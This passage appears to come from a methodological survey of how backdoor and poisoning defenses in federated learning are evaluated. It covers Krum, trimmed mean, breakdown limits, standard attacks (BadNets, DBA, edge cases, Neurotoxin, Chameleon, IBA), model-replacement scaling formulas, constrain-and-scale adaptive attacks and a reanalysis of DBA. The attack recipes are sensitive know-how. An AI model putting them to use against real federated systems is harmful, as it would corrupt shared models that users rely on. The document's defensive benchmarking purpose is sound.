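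If N grows tenfold while M and K stay the same, malicious updates become ten times rarer, and almost any defense will look better. If M/N and K stay the same instead, the server receives nearly the same mix of honest and malicious updates, but each client returns about once in 100 rounds rather than once in 10. This hardly affects Krum, which uses only one round of updates at a time, but it is a serious problem for FLDetector, which needs each client's recent history. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector and FedRecover incompatible with cross-device learning for this reason.

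With M and K/N fixed, each round still includes one malicious update on average, but it is now one of 100 updates instead of one of 10. At a server rate of 1 and with equal weights, an attacker must therefore scale the update a hundredfold instead of tenfold to replace the model, which makes it easier to catch with norm clipping. With M/N and K/N fixed, the average malicious fraction per round does not change, but rounds with an attacker majority almost never occur.

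All four versions also change the clients' data. Split among 1,000 clients, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images come to only 50 each, too few to fill a batch of 64. With K = 10, the sampled clients hold 500 images in total instead of 5,000, so the model learns more slowly. Lower clean accuracy after 300 rounds is therefore weak evidence of the attack's effect.

When Shaaban and colleagues raised the number of clients from 100 to 300, accuracy under attack fell, especially on Fashion-MNIST. They concluded that the attack is more effective in larger federations. But if the clients divide the whole training set, each one has 200 images instead of 600, and they also note that spreading the data slows convergence. The malicious shares in this experiment start at 10%, so there is no attack-free run for each population size, and the decline could come from the attack, slower training or both.

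When the number of clients changes, a tester can't fix both the total amount of data and the amount per client. One option is to give every client 50 images at both population sizes, so that the smaller federation, with 100 clients, uses only 5,000 images. A dataset with real users is better. For example, sampling 1,000 and then 10,000 Reddit authors keeps the typical client the same, and the total grows as it would in a real deployment.

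Two studies changed one quantity at a time. Xie and colleagues kept the population and the malicious share fixed on Fashion-MNIST and raised the fraction of clients taking part from 1% to 100%, which had almost no effect on PoisonedFL or the older attacks. Bouchiha and colleagues held the malicious share at 15% and compared networks of different sizes, using Neurotoxin on the motion data. The effect of network size depended on whether a central server did the aggregating. Results stayed stable with a server as the network grew, but without one, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a third filter, MMAD, let more of the backdoor through, especially in the larger networks.

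### Defenses that are told how many attackers there are

Like Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean sometimes receives the true number of attackers in tests. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, it discards as many values from each end as there are compromised clients. Bouchiha and colleagues define a more realistic threat model, in which the defender knows neither the overall malicious share nor the share among its own neighbors.

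To work out the harm from guessing in the running example, suppose Multi-Krum assumes the same number f of malicious updates in every round, discards the f updates that look worst and averages the rest. Suppose also that it ranks every malicious update as worse than every honest one.

| Assumed f | Rounds in which malicious updates get through | Honest updates discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0% |
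| 1 | 26% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

Setting f = 1, the correct average, lets malicious updates through in about 78 of 300 rounds. Setting f = 3 prevents this in nearly all of those rounds but discards more than a fifth of the honest updates. If f were set to the true number in each round, both columns would be zero. A real filter would do worse because it also makes ranking errors.

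Guessing too high can also make Krum easier to fool, because it compares each update with only its K − f − 2 nearest neighbors. If c attackers send identical updates, each gets a perfect score once

c ≥ K − f − 1

With K = 10, this takes eight attackers at f = 1, six at f = 3 and three at f = 6. Krum's guarantee does not hold for f = 6 at this sample size, but code may still allow that setting. Fewer attackers can also succeed if the honest updates are far enough apart.

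The trimmed mean fails more gradually. If the server discards b values from each end and no more than b updates are malicious, every value it keeps lies within the range of the honest ones. With K = 10, b = 1 and three attackers who all send very large values, two of those values remain among the eight the server averages, and nothing limits their size. With b = 4, the server averages only two values per weight and discards most of the honest values.

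Other defenses, such as FedRecover, need to know which clients are malicious. Khan and colleagues simulated detection errors on FEMNIST by leaving 30% of the malicious clients undetected and wrongly flagging 30% of the honest ones. The repaired model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without any attack.

A run with the true number or the true list is still useful as an upper bound if the paper labels it as one. The main result should use a fixed value that the server could have chosen in advance, with more runs at half and double that value.

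### Breakdown limits

Theory limits how many malicious updates each rule can tolerate. The table gives the maximum for rounds of three sizes. FedDAB, the defense that Zhang and colleagues propose, filters out clients whose updates point in an unusual direction or disagree with the others on the signs of important weights.

| Rule | Condition | Of 10 updates | Of 20 | Of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
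| Plain average | No malicious updates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FedDAB | Fewer than a third malicious | 3 | 6 | 33 |
| Krum | K ≥ 2f + 3 | 3 | 8 | 48 |
| Trimmed mean, median | Fewer than half malicious | 4 | 9 | 49 |

The trimmed mean tolerates its maximum share of malicious updates only if the server trims as much as possible. All these limits apply to single rounds and depend on K, the number of updates in the round. Krum tolerates 30% malicious updates in a round of ten and 48% in a round of 100, so small simulations understate the share it could tolerate in large deployments.

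A guarantee can weaken well before the number of attackers reaches the point where it no longer applies. FedDAB's theorem bounds how far the combined update can be from the honest average. Part of that bound is the variation among honest clients multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of attackers. For 20 nodes, the factor is at least 1.9 with three malicious nodes and at least 12 with six. Zhang and colleagues use six by default in their experiments, so their main results are at the edge of the range the theorem covers, and their runs with eight and ten malicious nodes are outside it.

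In experiments, defenses often succeed beyond the limits and fail within them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST with a simple fixed trigger, FedDAB held ASR to 4.2% and Multi-Krum held it to 10.5% when half of the nodes were malicious, a share at which neither has a guarantee. In Kim and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 with highly skewed clients, a similar attack reached 99% ASR against Multi-Krum, although only four of the 20 clients were malicious, well within Krum's limit.

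Besides a limit on malicious clients, Krum's guarantee requires that honest updates vary little compared with their average size, a condition that highly skewed data can violate. The guarantee also covers only progress on the main task, and a model can make excellent progress while learning a backdoor. The limit assumes the worst possible attacker, whereas ten clients that merely train on poisoned images don't exploit their numbers as a coordinated group would. Passing a test beyond the limit is therefore weak evidence of robustness, unless the attack was designed for that defense.

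Defenses that don't compare clients have no limit of this kind. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) screens the training images on each client before training starts, removing the most suspicious and blurring the doubtful ones. Whether this works depends on how much of a client's own data is poisoned and whether the client runs the screening. The screening is placed inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the device's owner can't alter. A sweep of the malicious share for such a defense should therefore vary the fraction of clients that bypass the screening.

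### How to report sensitivity

The basic result is a plot with the malicious share on the horizontal axis and two curves, one for the defense and one for undefended FedAvg under the same attack. In the running example, M could be 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Most published sweeps leave out the low shares, where real attacks on phones would fall. A logarithmic axis, with zero marked separately, makes that range easier to read.

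Measuring at a malicious share of zero gives the metric's value without an attack. Bouchiha and colleagues report an ASR of 11% to 12% on MNIST, but their sweep has no zero point, so this could be a faint backdoor or, if the triggered test set includes images of the target class, no backdoor at all.

Clean accuracy should also be plotted against the malicious share, because a defense can keep ASR flat by rejecting more and more honest clients. Accuracy also falls when the tester converts honest clients into malicious ones, since less honest data remains. Kim and colleagues separate the two effects with a control, a FedAvg run that leaves out exactly the malicious clients. The control reached 52.7% accuracy and an ASR of 0.3%, while their defense reached 52.4% and 0.5%, so screening lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. Running this control at every malicious share would make the comparison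 fair across the whole curve.

A paper can then state the malicious share at which ASR crosses a threshold chosen in advance. Bouchiha and colleagues count an ASR of 50% as a failure, though a deployment where one triggered error does serious harm would need a much lower threshold. The paper should report the share as an interval between two tested values, such as "between 5% and 10%", because the shares in between were not tested.

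Some curves cross more than once. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, the distributed-pattern attack against undefended FedAvg reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 74% with six malicious nodes, 23% with eight and 61% with ten. Two additional attackers probably didn't weaken the backdoor that much. Zhang and colleagues recorded ASR in whichever round had the highest test accuracy, and a different round might have given a different order. Each point therefore needs several seeds, with their spread shown. Choosing nested sets of attackers, so that the five malicious clients at M = 5 include the two at M = 2, keeps the choice of clients from adding noise to the curve.

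Reporting how often malicious clients were actually sampled matters most when their share is low. With one malicious client among 1,000 and K = 10 clients sampled per round, the malicious client is selected three times on average in 300 rounds, and about one run in 20 contains no attack. Averaging such runs with the others would make the defense look better than it is.

A paper that makes any claim about scale must test at least two population sizes and state which of M, M/N, K, K/N and data per client it held fixed. For a cross-device defense, the most informative comparison keeps M/N, K and data per client fixed, because it tests whether the defense still works when clients rarely return. A paper on a cross-silo defense could compare 10 and 50 organizations, with all of them taking part, and label the horizontal axis with both the number and the percentage of malicious organizations.

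Six malicious shares, two population sizes and three seeds make 36 runs for each pair of attack and defense, which is too many for a large comparison. A reasonable way to reduce the number is to run the full curve only for FedAvg and the proposed defense, under the strongest available attack. The other combinations need runs only at zero, at a low share and at the share where the proposed defense began to fail.

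## The standard attacks and what each one tests

An attack that defeats one defense may be harmless against another. Norm clipping, for example, stops an attacker who sends one very large update but does little against poison spread across many updates of ordinary size. FLPoison implements 15 attacks and BackFed 14, and few defense papers have room for them all. Choosing among them is easier if each attack tests a different weakness.

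### Fixed and distributed triggers

The simplest backdoor attack is BadNets, which comes from research on centralized training. The attacker stamps the same patch on some training images, changes their labels to the target class and trains as usual. Dao and colleagues use a patch of 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, 4 × 4 on FEMNIST and 10 × 10 on Tiny-ImageNet, which covers 2.0% to 2.4% of the image. The attacker also keeps clean images in every batch. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that without enough of them, the model labels most inputs as the target class.

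A fixed trigger tests whether a defense detects poison that builds up slowly in updates of normal size. The attacker makes no attempt to hide, so every backdoor defense should pass this test. The attack still belongs in the suite because it needs almost no tuning. In the FLPoison benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that BadNets, a fixed-trigger attack, had the highest average success rate of the seven data-poisoning and hybrid attacks they ran, several of which were more elaborate. They attributed this to the elaborate attacks having many settings that must suit the dataset and the training algorithm. A defense may therefore stop a sophisticated attack only because the attack was badly tuned.

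The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the patch among the malicious clients. Each client stamps only its own piece on its training images, and the tester stamps the whole patch on the test images. Because the malicious clients learn different patterns, their updates should be less alike, which makes DBA a natural test for defenses such as FoolsGold that look for similar updates. Researchers disagree about whether splitting the patch also strengthens the backdoor. FLPoison's version of DBA scales up the malicious updates, while Dao and colleagues' main tests don't, so researchers need to report which version they ran.

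### Edge-case inputs

Wang and colleagues use rare inputs instead of a patch. They define an edge case as an input whose probability under the normal data is at most some small positive p. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labeled them as trucks. For handwritten digits, they took sevens from old Swedish church records and labeled them as ones.

Honest clients have few edge-case images, so their training does little to correct the wrong label. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest clients some of these images with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five of their tasks as the honest clients' share grew, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the images. Edge cases therefore test defenses that rely on honest training to remove a backdoor.

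Edge-case attacks also show whether a defense works by excluding clients with unusual data. When Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest images between the attacker and ten honest clients, Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum accepted their updates only when several of the ten honest clients were in the same round. An edge-case test should include honest clients like these and report the model's accuracy on their images.

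To measure the success rate of an edge-case attack, the tester needs a separate set of rare images, whereas for a patch attack they can stamp the patch on thousands of ordinary test images. The edge-case result also depends on how closely the rare test images resemble the ones the attacker trained on.

### Scaling, and staying under a norm limit

Averaging dilutes a malicious update, and model replacement undoes the dilution. Suppose client a wants the next shared model to equal its own backdoored model X. Under the update formula for FedAvg,

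X = wₜ + η · (pₐΔₐ + the weighted sum of the honest updates)

Near convergence, the honest updates point in different directions and largely cancel, so their sum is close to zero. The attacker can then solve for the update it needs to send:

Δₐ ≈ (X − wₜ) / (η · pₐ)

With equal weights, pₐ = 1/K, so the scaling factor is K/η. In the running example, K = 10, so the factor is 10 at a server rate of 1 and 100 at a rate of 0.1. If the server weights clients by data size, the factor at η = 1 is the total number of examples among the sampled clients divided by the attacker's number. An attacker with 100 images among nine honest clients with 500 each must scale its update by 46. An attacker that reports more images needs less scaling, which makes its update less conspicuous.

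Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't have to know the scaling factor. It can raise the factor round by round and measure how well the backdoor works in the model the server sends back. Replacement works less well early in training because the honest updates don't yet cancel out, so the starting round is part of the test. In the running example, clean accuracy has reached 74% when the attack starts.

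Model replacement tests whether a defense limits the influence of a single client. A norm limit does this directly by capping the length of each update. With a cap of S, one attacker can move the model by at most ηS/K in a round, which is S/10 when K = 10 and η = 1. If the backdoor requires a larger change, the attacker must spread it over more rounds or choose a backdoor that requires a smaller one.

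Wang and colleagues look for such a backdoor with projected gradient descent. The attacker trains on poisoned data and, whenever its model moves further than a distance δ from the shared model, pulls it back to that distance and continues training. This searches for the best backdoor within the limit, whereas clipping by the server shortens a finished update that the attacker optimized without one. They suggest setting δ to the server's threshold, which assumes that the attacker knows it. They also combine projection with scaling, keeping the enlarged update within δ.

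Sun and colleagues reported in 2019 that norm clipping considerably limited the backdoors then known, but they warned that better attacks might exist under the same limit, especially for an attacker who could plan over several rounds. A year later, Wang and colleagues' projected edge-case attacks got past norm clipping and the four other defenses they tested. *FTA* (2023) instead learned a flexible trigger that needs only a small change to the model. In its tests, the server set each round's norm limit to the average length of the updates, leaving out the longest and shortest. This undermined earlier attacks on three image datasets but affected FTA's own attack less. Good results against model replacement alone are therefore weak evidence of how a norm limit will do against an attacker who expects one.

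### Backdoors that outlast the attack

After the attacker leaves, updates from honest clients gradually erase most backdoors. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) slows this down by choosing which weights to poison. The attacker uses the last change in the shared model to predict what honest clients will change next. It avoids the k% of weights that changed most, so the backdoor sits in weights that honest training rarely changes. This restriction hinders the attacker little, because a small number of weights accounts for most of the length of a typical honest update.

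Neurotoxin was tested with norm clipping on, at the tightest threshold that didn't disturb convergence. On next-word prediction with Reddit data, an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds, while Neurotoxin's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds.

The parameter k in Neurotoxin can be read in two ways. The algorithm avoids the top k% of weights, but the accompanying text also describes confining the attack to the bottom k%, as does FLPoison's description. At k = 1%, the attacker can change 99% of the weights under the first reading and 1% under the second.

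In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) tested which of the honest clients' images erase a backdoor. In their CIFAR-10 example, the attacker labels cars in front of striped walls as birds. They planted this backdoor and then removed different kinds of images from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed the other cars and faded sooner when they removed the birds, while removing other classes made little difference. Ordinary cars look like the poisoned images but have a different label, so training on them weakens the backdoor. Birds have the attacker's chosen label, and training on them helps preserve the backdoor.

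The Chameleon attack has two stages. The attacker first trains the layers that extract features, so that the features of poisoned images are far from those of ordinary cars and close to those of birds. The attacker then freezes those layers and trains the final classifier. With norm clipping on, Chameleon's backdoors lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those of earlier attacks.

Both attacks test what happens after the last poisoned update, so an experiment that stops when the attack does can't measure it. Dai and Li's results imply that how long a backdoor lasts depends on the source and target classes and on how many honest clients hold examples of them. They also found that a larger proportion of poisoned images in each batch made the backdoor fade sooner, so the proportion that gives the highest success rate during the attack may not give the longest-lasting backdoor.

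### Optimized triggers

In A3FL and IBA, the attackers optimize the trigger as well as the model. In A3FL, one malicious client adjusts the pixels of a small patch on its own data and shares the result with the others. In IBA, the attackers train an image-generating network that adds a different perturbation to each image. Both attacks use the current shared model as a guide, so their triggers come to resemble features that the model already associates with the target class. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers could succeed on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning.

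When the trigger is optimized, the poisoned updates don't have to change the model as much, so they are harder to detect by inspecting updates. Optimized triggers therefore test whether a defense makes the model itself less susceptible or only removes suspicious updates.

These attacks also require more communication and computation. The attackers have to exchange the trigger or generator as it changes. In IBA, each malicious client also trains its generator until the attack reaches a set success rate on local data, which Dao and colleagues consider a possible bottleneck in a real system. A paper that uses IBA should report how long the attackers trained compared with honest clients.

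### What the attacks achieve without a defense

The table adds lifespans to Dao and colleagues' success rates against undefended FedAvg with 10% of clients malicious. Lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack for which ASR stayed above 50%. They followed each model for 300 rounds after the attack, so a lifespan of 299 means ASR was still above 50% when the experiment ended.

| Attack | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Lifespan, CIFAR-10 | ASR, FEMNIST | Lifespan, FEMNIST |
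|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58% | 263 | 65% | 48 |
| Distributed pattern | 38% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge case | 47% | 0 | 92% | 198 |
| A3FL | 97% | 299 | 60% | 40 |
| IBA | 100% | 299 | 98% | 299 |

The distributed attack fails on FEMNIST even with no defense, so a low ASR there is not evidence that a defense works. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern has a lifespan of 263 rounds without Neurotoxin or Chameleon. A durability test in that setting would have to run well beyond 300 rounds to show what either method adds.

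Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors generally persist longer than fixed patterns. The FEMNIST results support this, with a lifespan of 198 rounds for the edge-case backdoor and 48 for the fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case attack averaged less than 50% before it ended, so its lifespan of zero doesn't measure how quickly the backdoor faded.

### Untargeted attacks

Most untargeted attacks are formulas for the update that malicious clients send. Benchmarks use the following attacks most, and the descriptions follow those that Zhang and colleagues give for FLPoison.

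| Attack | What malicious clients do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Train on wrong labels, for instance by reversing the order of the classes | Resistance to crude data poisoning |
| Sign flipping | Send their own update multiplied by a negative number | Limits on obvious outliers |
| ALIE ("a little is enough") | Shift every weight slightly away from the honest average | Trust in anything close to the middle |
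| Inner-product manipulation | Send the honest average multiplied by −ε | Rules that limit distance but ignore direction |
| Fang | Push weights against their current direction, as far as the server's rule allows | Weaknesses of one particular rule |
| MinMax | Deviate as far as possible without being further from any honest update than two honest updates are from each other | Filters based on the largest distance |
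| MinSum | Do the same with the sum of squared distances | Filters based on total distance |

Khan and colleagues call the Fang attack Stat-Opt. Label flipping can also be used for a targeted attack if the attacker relabels one class as another.

ALIE assumes that honest values for each weight follow a normal distribution and moves the malicious values z standard deviations from the mean. Its effect can depend heavily on z. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, the attackers need seven honest values further out than their own to form a majority of 11. The malicious values must therefore lie beyond the other nine of the 16 honest values, which gives z ≈ 0.16. A shift that small is hard to detect, but it may also do little harm. In FLPoison, ALIE lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about one point, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that z needs manual tuning.

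In inner-product manipulation, the size of ε determines whether the attack reverses the average update. If 16 honest clients send updates that average g and four attackers each send −εg, the plain average is (16 − 4ε)g/20, which reverses direction once ε exceeds 4. Smaller values only slow training under plain averaging, but they keep the malicious updates closer to the honest ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the field has split, with researchers testing untargeted defenses on untargeted attacks and backdoor defenses on backdoors. But in their own experiments, FLAME, a backdoor defense, was among the best against untargeted attacks, and Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan (which combines Krum with trimming) did well against data poisoning, although they come from research on untargeted attacks. They recommend Krum and Multi-Krum as comparisons in studies of data poisoning and FLAME in studies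 of model poisoning.

A backdoor defense should also be tested against an untargeted attack if its paper claims protection against poisoning in general, or if it replaces the server's averaging rule or excludes clients. An attacker who can't plant a backdoor may still be able to exploit these last two changes to lower the model's accuracy. One or two untargeted attacks are enough. Fang is a good choice because it ranked near the top in FLPoison on both IID and non-IID data, and MinMax can be added for defenses that measure distances between updates. A defense that only searches a finished model for triggers, and makes no wider claim, doesn't need these tests.

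### Why passing fixed attacks is not enough

Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the papers they surveyed used simple attacks. They consider these attacks weak, even when the attacker has many advantages, and they count the choice of attack among the most important parts of an evaluation.

Simple attacks were among the strongest in FLPoison's results. Averaged over its defenses on CIFAR-10, random noise cut accuracy from 71% to 50% and sign flipping cut it to 54%. Fang cut it to 51%, but MinMax and MinSum only to 66%. The simple attacks did well because many defenses have no good way of discarding large outliers, though Zhang and colleagues also note that Krum, the median and similar rules deal with these attacks effectively. An average over many defenses is a poor guide to the worst case for one of them, so a test should include simple attacks but not rely on them alone.

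Any fixed list contains only attacks designed before the defense existed. Every defense relies on some measurable difference between malicious and honest updates, such as length, direction or consistency over time. Testing with attacks that ignore this difference can show that the defense catches careless attackers, but not how it performs when an attacker has read the paper and reduces the difference on purpose.

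Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if small changes to an input can fool a network, then a small change to its weights can plant a backdoor. One condition is that a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, which limits how far the theorem applies to practical networks. The theorem also shows only that backdoored weights exist close to the original ones, and an attacker would still have to move the server's model to those weights through averaged updates. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a backdoor requires a large change to the weights.

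An adaptive attack is one that its designer builds against the particular defense. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described a general recipe in 2018, which they call constrain-and-scale. The attacker trains its model to minimize

L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

The first term measures errors on the ordinary and backdoor tasks. The second measures how anomalous the model is by the defense's criterion, such as its distance from the shared model. A smaller α puts more weight on evasion. After training, the attacker scales up the update.

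They found that a simpler method worked better against a plain limit on length. The attacker trains without any constraint and then scales the update to the maximum allowed length. If the limit is 3 and the update has length 0.5, the attacker can multiply it by 6. With K = 10 and η = 1, that moves the shared model about 60% of the way to the backdoored one.

A convincing adaptive test takes several steps.

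1. State what the attacker knows about the rule, its thresholds and the honest updates.
2. Identify the quantity that the defense uses to tell malicious updates from honest ones.
3. Add that quantity to the attacker's objective, or search for the strongest update that stays below the threshold.
4. Tune the attack against the defense with as much care as went into tuning the defense.
5. Run the same attack without the defense, to make sure that evasion hasn't already made it harmless.

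The last step matters because evading a defense constrains the attack, and Zhang and colleagues observe that attacks with too many constraints can lose much of their effect. If the attacker can evade a defense only by sending harmless updates, the defense has worked. FLDetector failed Khan and colleagues' adaptive test in nearly every setting.

The main objection to adaptive attacks is that they can assume an attacker with too much knowledge or computing time. Khan and colleagues' attacker usually sees every honest update, but a compromised phone normally can't read what other phones send. By contrast, Dao and colleagues' attacker doesn't even know the server's rule. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker trained for six local epochs on CIFAR-10 while honest clients trained for two. The extra epochs would be harmless on a server but could make a slow device miss its deadline.

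The objection is stronger for knowledge of honest updates than for knowledge of the defense. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works (Kerckhoffs's principle), and a published defense is public anyway. Honest updates are much harder to obtain, though an attacker can estimate them by training its own clients honestly or, as Neurotoxin does, from the last change in the shared model. The main adaptive test should therefore give the attacker the defense's rule and let it estimate the rest. A second run that gives the attacker full access to honest updates is useful as a worst case. A defense that fails only in that run may still be worth deploying, depending on whether such an attacker is plausible in the reader's setting.

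### A minimal suite

Six attacks cover the main properties of a backdoor defense.

| What the defense must do | Attack | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop poison that builds up in normal updates | Fixed pattern | Random sampling, no scaling |
| Limit the influence of one client | Model replacement | One attacker in one round, scaled by K/η |
| Work when updates obey a norm limit and honest data don't correct the backdoor | Edge case with projection | δ at the server's limit; a second run in which some honest clients hold the rare images |
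| Prevent lasting backdoors | Neurotoxin | Training continues until the undefended backdoor fades |
| Resist triggers that exploit existing features | IBA, or A3FL if computing time is short | Training time reported for attackers and honest clients |
| Withstand an attacker who knows the defense | Adaptive attack | Rule known, honest updates estimated |

Neurotoxin is a better default than Chameleon because it also works on text. DBA is worth adding if the defense looks for similarities between clients, provided several attackers take part in the same rounds. The tester should retune or replace any attack that fails against undefended FedAvg.

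For each attack, the paper should state these settings.

- The trigger's size, position and appearance, such as a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner. For an edge-case attack, it should give the source of the rare images and say how many the tester kept for measurement.
- The target class, and whether the attacker poisons images from all other classes or only one.
- The poisoned fraction of each batch. Bagdasaryan and colleagues poisoned 5 of 64 images for their pixel pattern, and Dao and colleagues poison 20 of 64.
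- The attackers' local epochs and learning rate, next to those of honest clients.
- The scaling factor with the K, η and client weights behind it, and any norm limit that the attacker respects.
- For optimized triggers, which client computes the trigger, how often it changes and how many training steps it takes.

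## Fair comparisons between attacks and errors in their code

Defenses are judged by how well they stop strong attacks, so benchmark designers need to know which attacks are strong and why. DBA, which splits a trigger among several clients, gained its reputation as a strong attack from an unfair comparison, because its original evaluation compared four attackers with one.

### Four attackers against one

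*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared an attack that splits the trigger among several clients with one in which a single client trains on the whole trigger. In the single-shot test on MNIST, the four DBA attackers sent scaled-up updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker sent one in round 18. Fifty rounds later, attack success was 89% for DBA and 21% for the single attacker. The paper concluded that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor more effective, more persistent and harder to detect.

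To make the comparison fair, they matched the number of trigger pixels. Suppose every attacker poisons 20 images in each batch of 64. Four attackers who each stamp a quarter of the trigger then use as many pixels in total as one attacker who stamps all of it, but they poison 80 images instead of 20 and send four updates instead of one. In the repeated version of the attack, the four attackers supplied four of the ten updates in every round, while the single attacker supplied one.

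A result in the same paper suggests that the number of attackers mattered. Under the similarity-based defense FoolsGold, DBA reached an attack success rate of 91.6% on MNIST by round 30, while the single attacker reached 2.9%. FoolsGold gave each DBA attacker less weight than the single attacker, but Xie, Huang and colleagues explain that DBA still did better because its four attackers' weights could add up to more than the single attacker's. Four attackers with the whole trigger might have had the same advantage. Xie, Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a centralized attack can use several clients, but their main experiments don't include that case.

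### The missing baseline

Lian and colleagues ran it in November 2026. They describe what an attacker spends, which they call the attacker budget, with five quantities:

- the number of malicious clients;
- the number of malicious updates they submit;
- the number of poisoned training examples behind those updates;
- the total weight of those updates in the server's averages;
- the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned examples.

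A tester can't match a split trigger and a whole trigger on all five. On MNIST, the whole trigger has four bars of four pixels each, or 16 pixels. An attacker who stamps the whole trigger on 20 images per batch modifies 320 pixels, while one who stamps a single bar on 20 images modifies 80. To bring the whole-trigger attack down to 80 pixels, the tester has to poison only five images per batch. The two attacks then modify the same number of pixels but poison different numbers of images.

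Papers therefore need to specify how they matched the attacks. Lian and colleagues ran two comparisons. In their terms, two attacks are update-matched if they have equal budgets of updates, poisoned examples and weight, and pixel-matched if they have equal budgets of updates and pixels. The table gives the average budgets under random sampling, relative to those of four attackers using the whole trigger.

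| Attack | Updates | Poisoned images | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, whole trigger | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Four attackers, whole trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Four attackers, two overlapping pieces each | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four attackers, whole trigger on fewer images | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The 2020 comparison matched the total number of trigger pixels between one attacker with the whole trigger and four attackers with one piece each. The values in the other two columns differ between these setups by a factor of four.

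The set-up uses the same population, sampling, partition and equal weights as the running example, but only four of the 100 clients are malicious. Under random sampling, the attack window lasts 200 rounds and contains 80 malicious updates on average. In separate runs, all four attackers join every round of a 20-round window, which also gives 80 malicious updates. In both cases, 100 rounds without attackers follow the window. The attackers don't scale their updates.

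For each random seed, all the attacks use the same clients, data and sampling sequence, so a difference between two attacks can't come from a lucky draw of clients. The main experiment covers MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each with a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, and CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and VGG-11. With later additions, the study has 875 runs.

### More attackers, not more pieces

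These attack success rates are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under random sampling, with the trigger pieces close together in the top left corner, as in the original DBA design.

| Attack | At the end of the attack | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, whole trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four attackers, whole trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| Four attackers, two overlapping pieces each | 88.4% | 56.6% |

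A comparison in the style of 2020 would use only the rows for one attacker with the whole trigger and four attackers with one piece each. After 100 rounds, the split trigger is 26.4 points ahead, and a reader would attribute that lead to splitting the trigger. With the missing row included, adding attackers accounts for a gain of 36.0 points and splitting the trigger for a loss of 9.6.

Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised attack success in every seed of every configuration where they measured the effect, with average increases of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest increases came from a test with 14 attackers instead of four; with four, the maximum was 64.6 points. Where they report the same tuning budget for split and unsplit triggers, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed attack success by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

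Tuning a baseline more carefully than its rival can create a gap as large as the one from adding attackers. Lian and colleagues chose the attackers' number of local epochs by testing four attackers with the whole trigger, then used that number for the split trigger too. On the small convolutional networks, they used two epochs, and the split trigger trailed by up to 56.1 points because it often failed to take hold. When both versions were tried with two, four and six epochs, each did best with six, and the split trigger led by 0.8 to 8.7 points. On CIFAR-10, both versions used six epochs, a number chosen by testing only the whole trigger.

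Lian and colleagues also recreated DBA's single-shot test on CIFAR-10, with the original scaling but different learning rates. Attackers sent scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 rounds, four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger were 8.5 points ahead of one attacker who struck once, in line with the original claim. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. One attacker who struck four times with the whole trigger came within 6.1 points of the four who used the whole trigger, and was about 6.7 points ahead of the four who used pieces.

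Some later attacks have the same problem. FCBA gives 14 clients different combinations of four trigger pieces, so comparing it with four-client DBA also changes the number of attackers. When Lian and colleagues gave 14 attackers the whole trigger instead, they found that FCBA's combinations added only 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 at the end of the attack and 9.1 points after 100 rounds. Going from one attacker to 14 added 48.7 and 58.2 points.

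### When splitting helps

Whether splitting a trigger helps or hurts the attack can depend on where the pieces are placed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split trigger's success after 100 rounds was 9.6 points below the whole trigger's when the pieces were close together, 3.8 points above it when they were eight pixels apart and 16.6 points above it when they were in the four corners of the image. Moving the pieces from close together to the corners raised the split trigger's success by 28.5 points and the whole trigger's by only 2.3. With the pieces in the corners, the split trigger also did better than the whole one on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, on grayscale CIFAR-10 and, by a small margin, on traffic signs.

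Xie, Huang and colleagues had found the opposite. In their scaled single-shot test, pieces in the four corners gave low attack success, possibly because convolutional layers process small neighborhoods and can't easily combine distant pieces. Lian and colleagues tested the corners with unscaled updates and random sampling, so the results don't directly conflict. Testing corner pieces in the scaled setting would show whether the schedule explains the difference. The corner layout also changes two things at once, because it puts the pieces further apart and closer to the edges of the image.

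A split trigger also lasts longer when the attackers' pieces overlap. When each attacker had two overlapping pieces instead of one, the attack's success rate after 100 rounds was 13 percentage points higher. This was about as high as with the whole trigger, although each attacker used only half the pixels.

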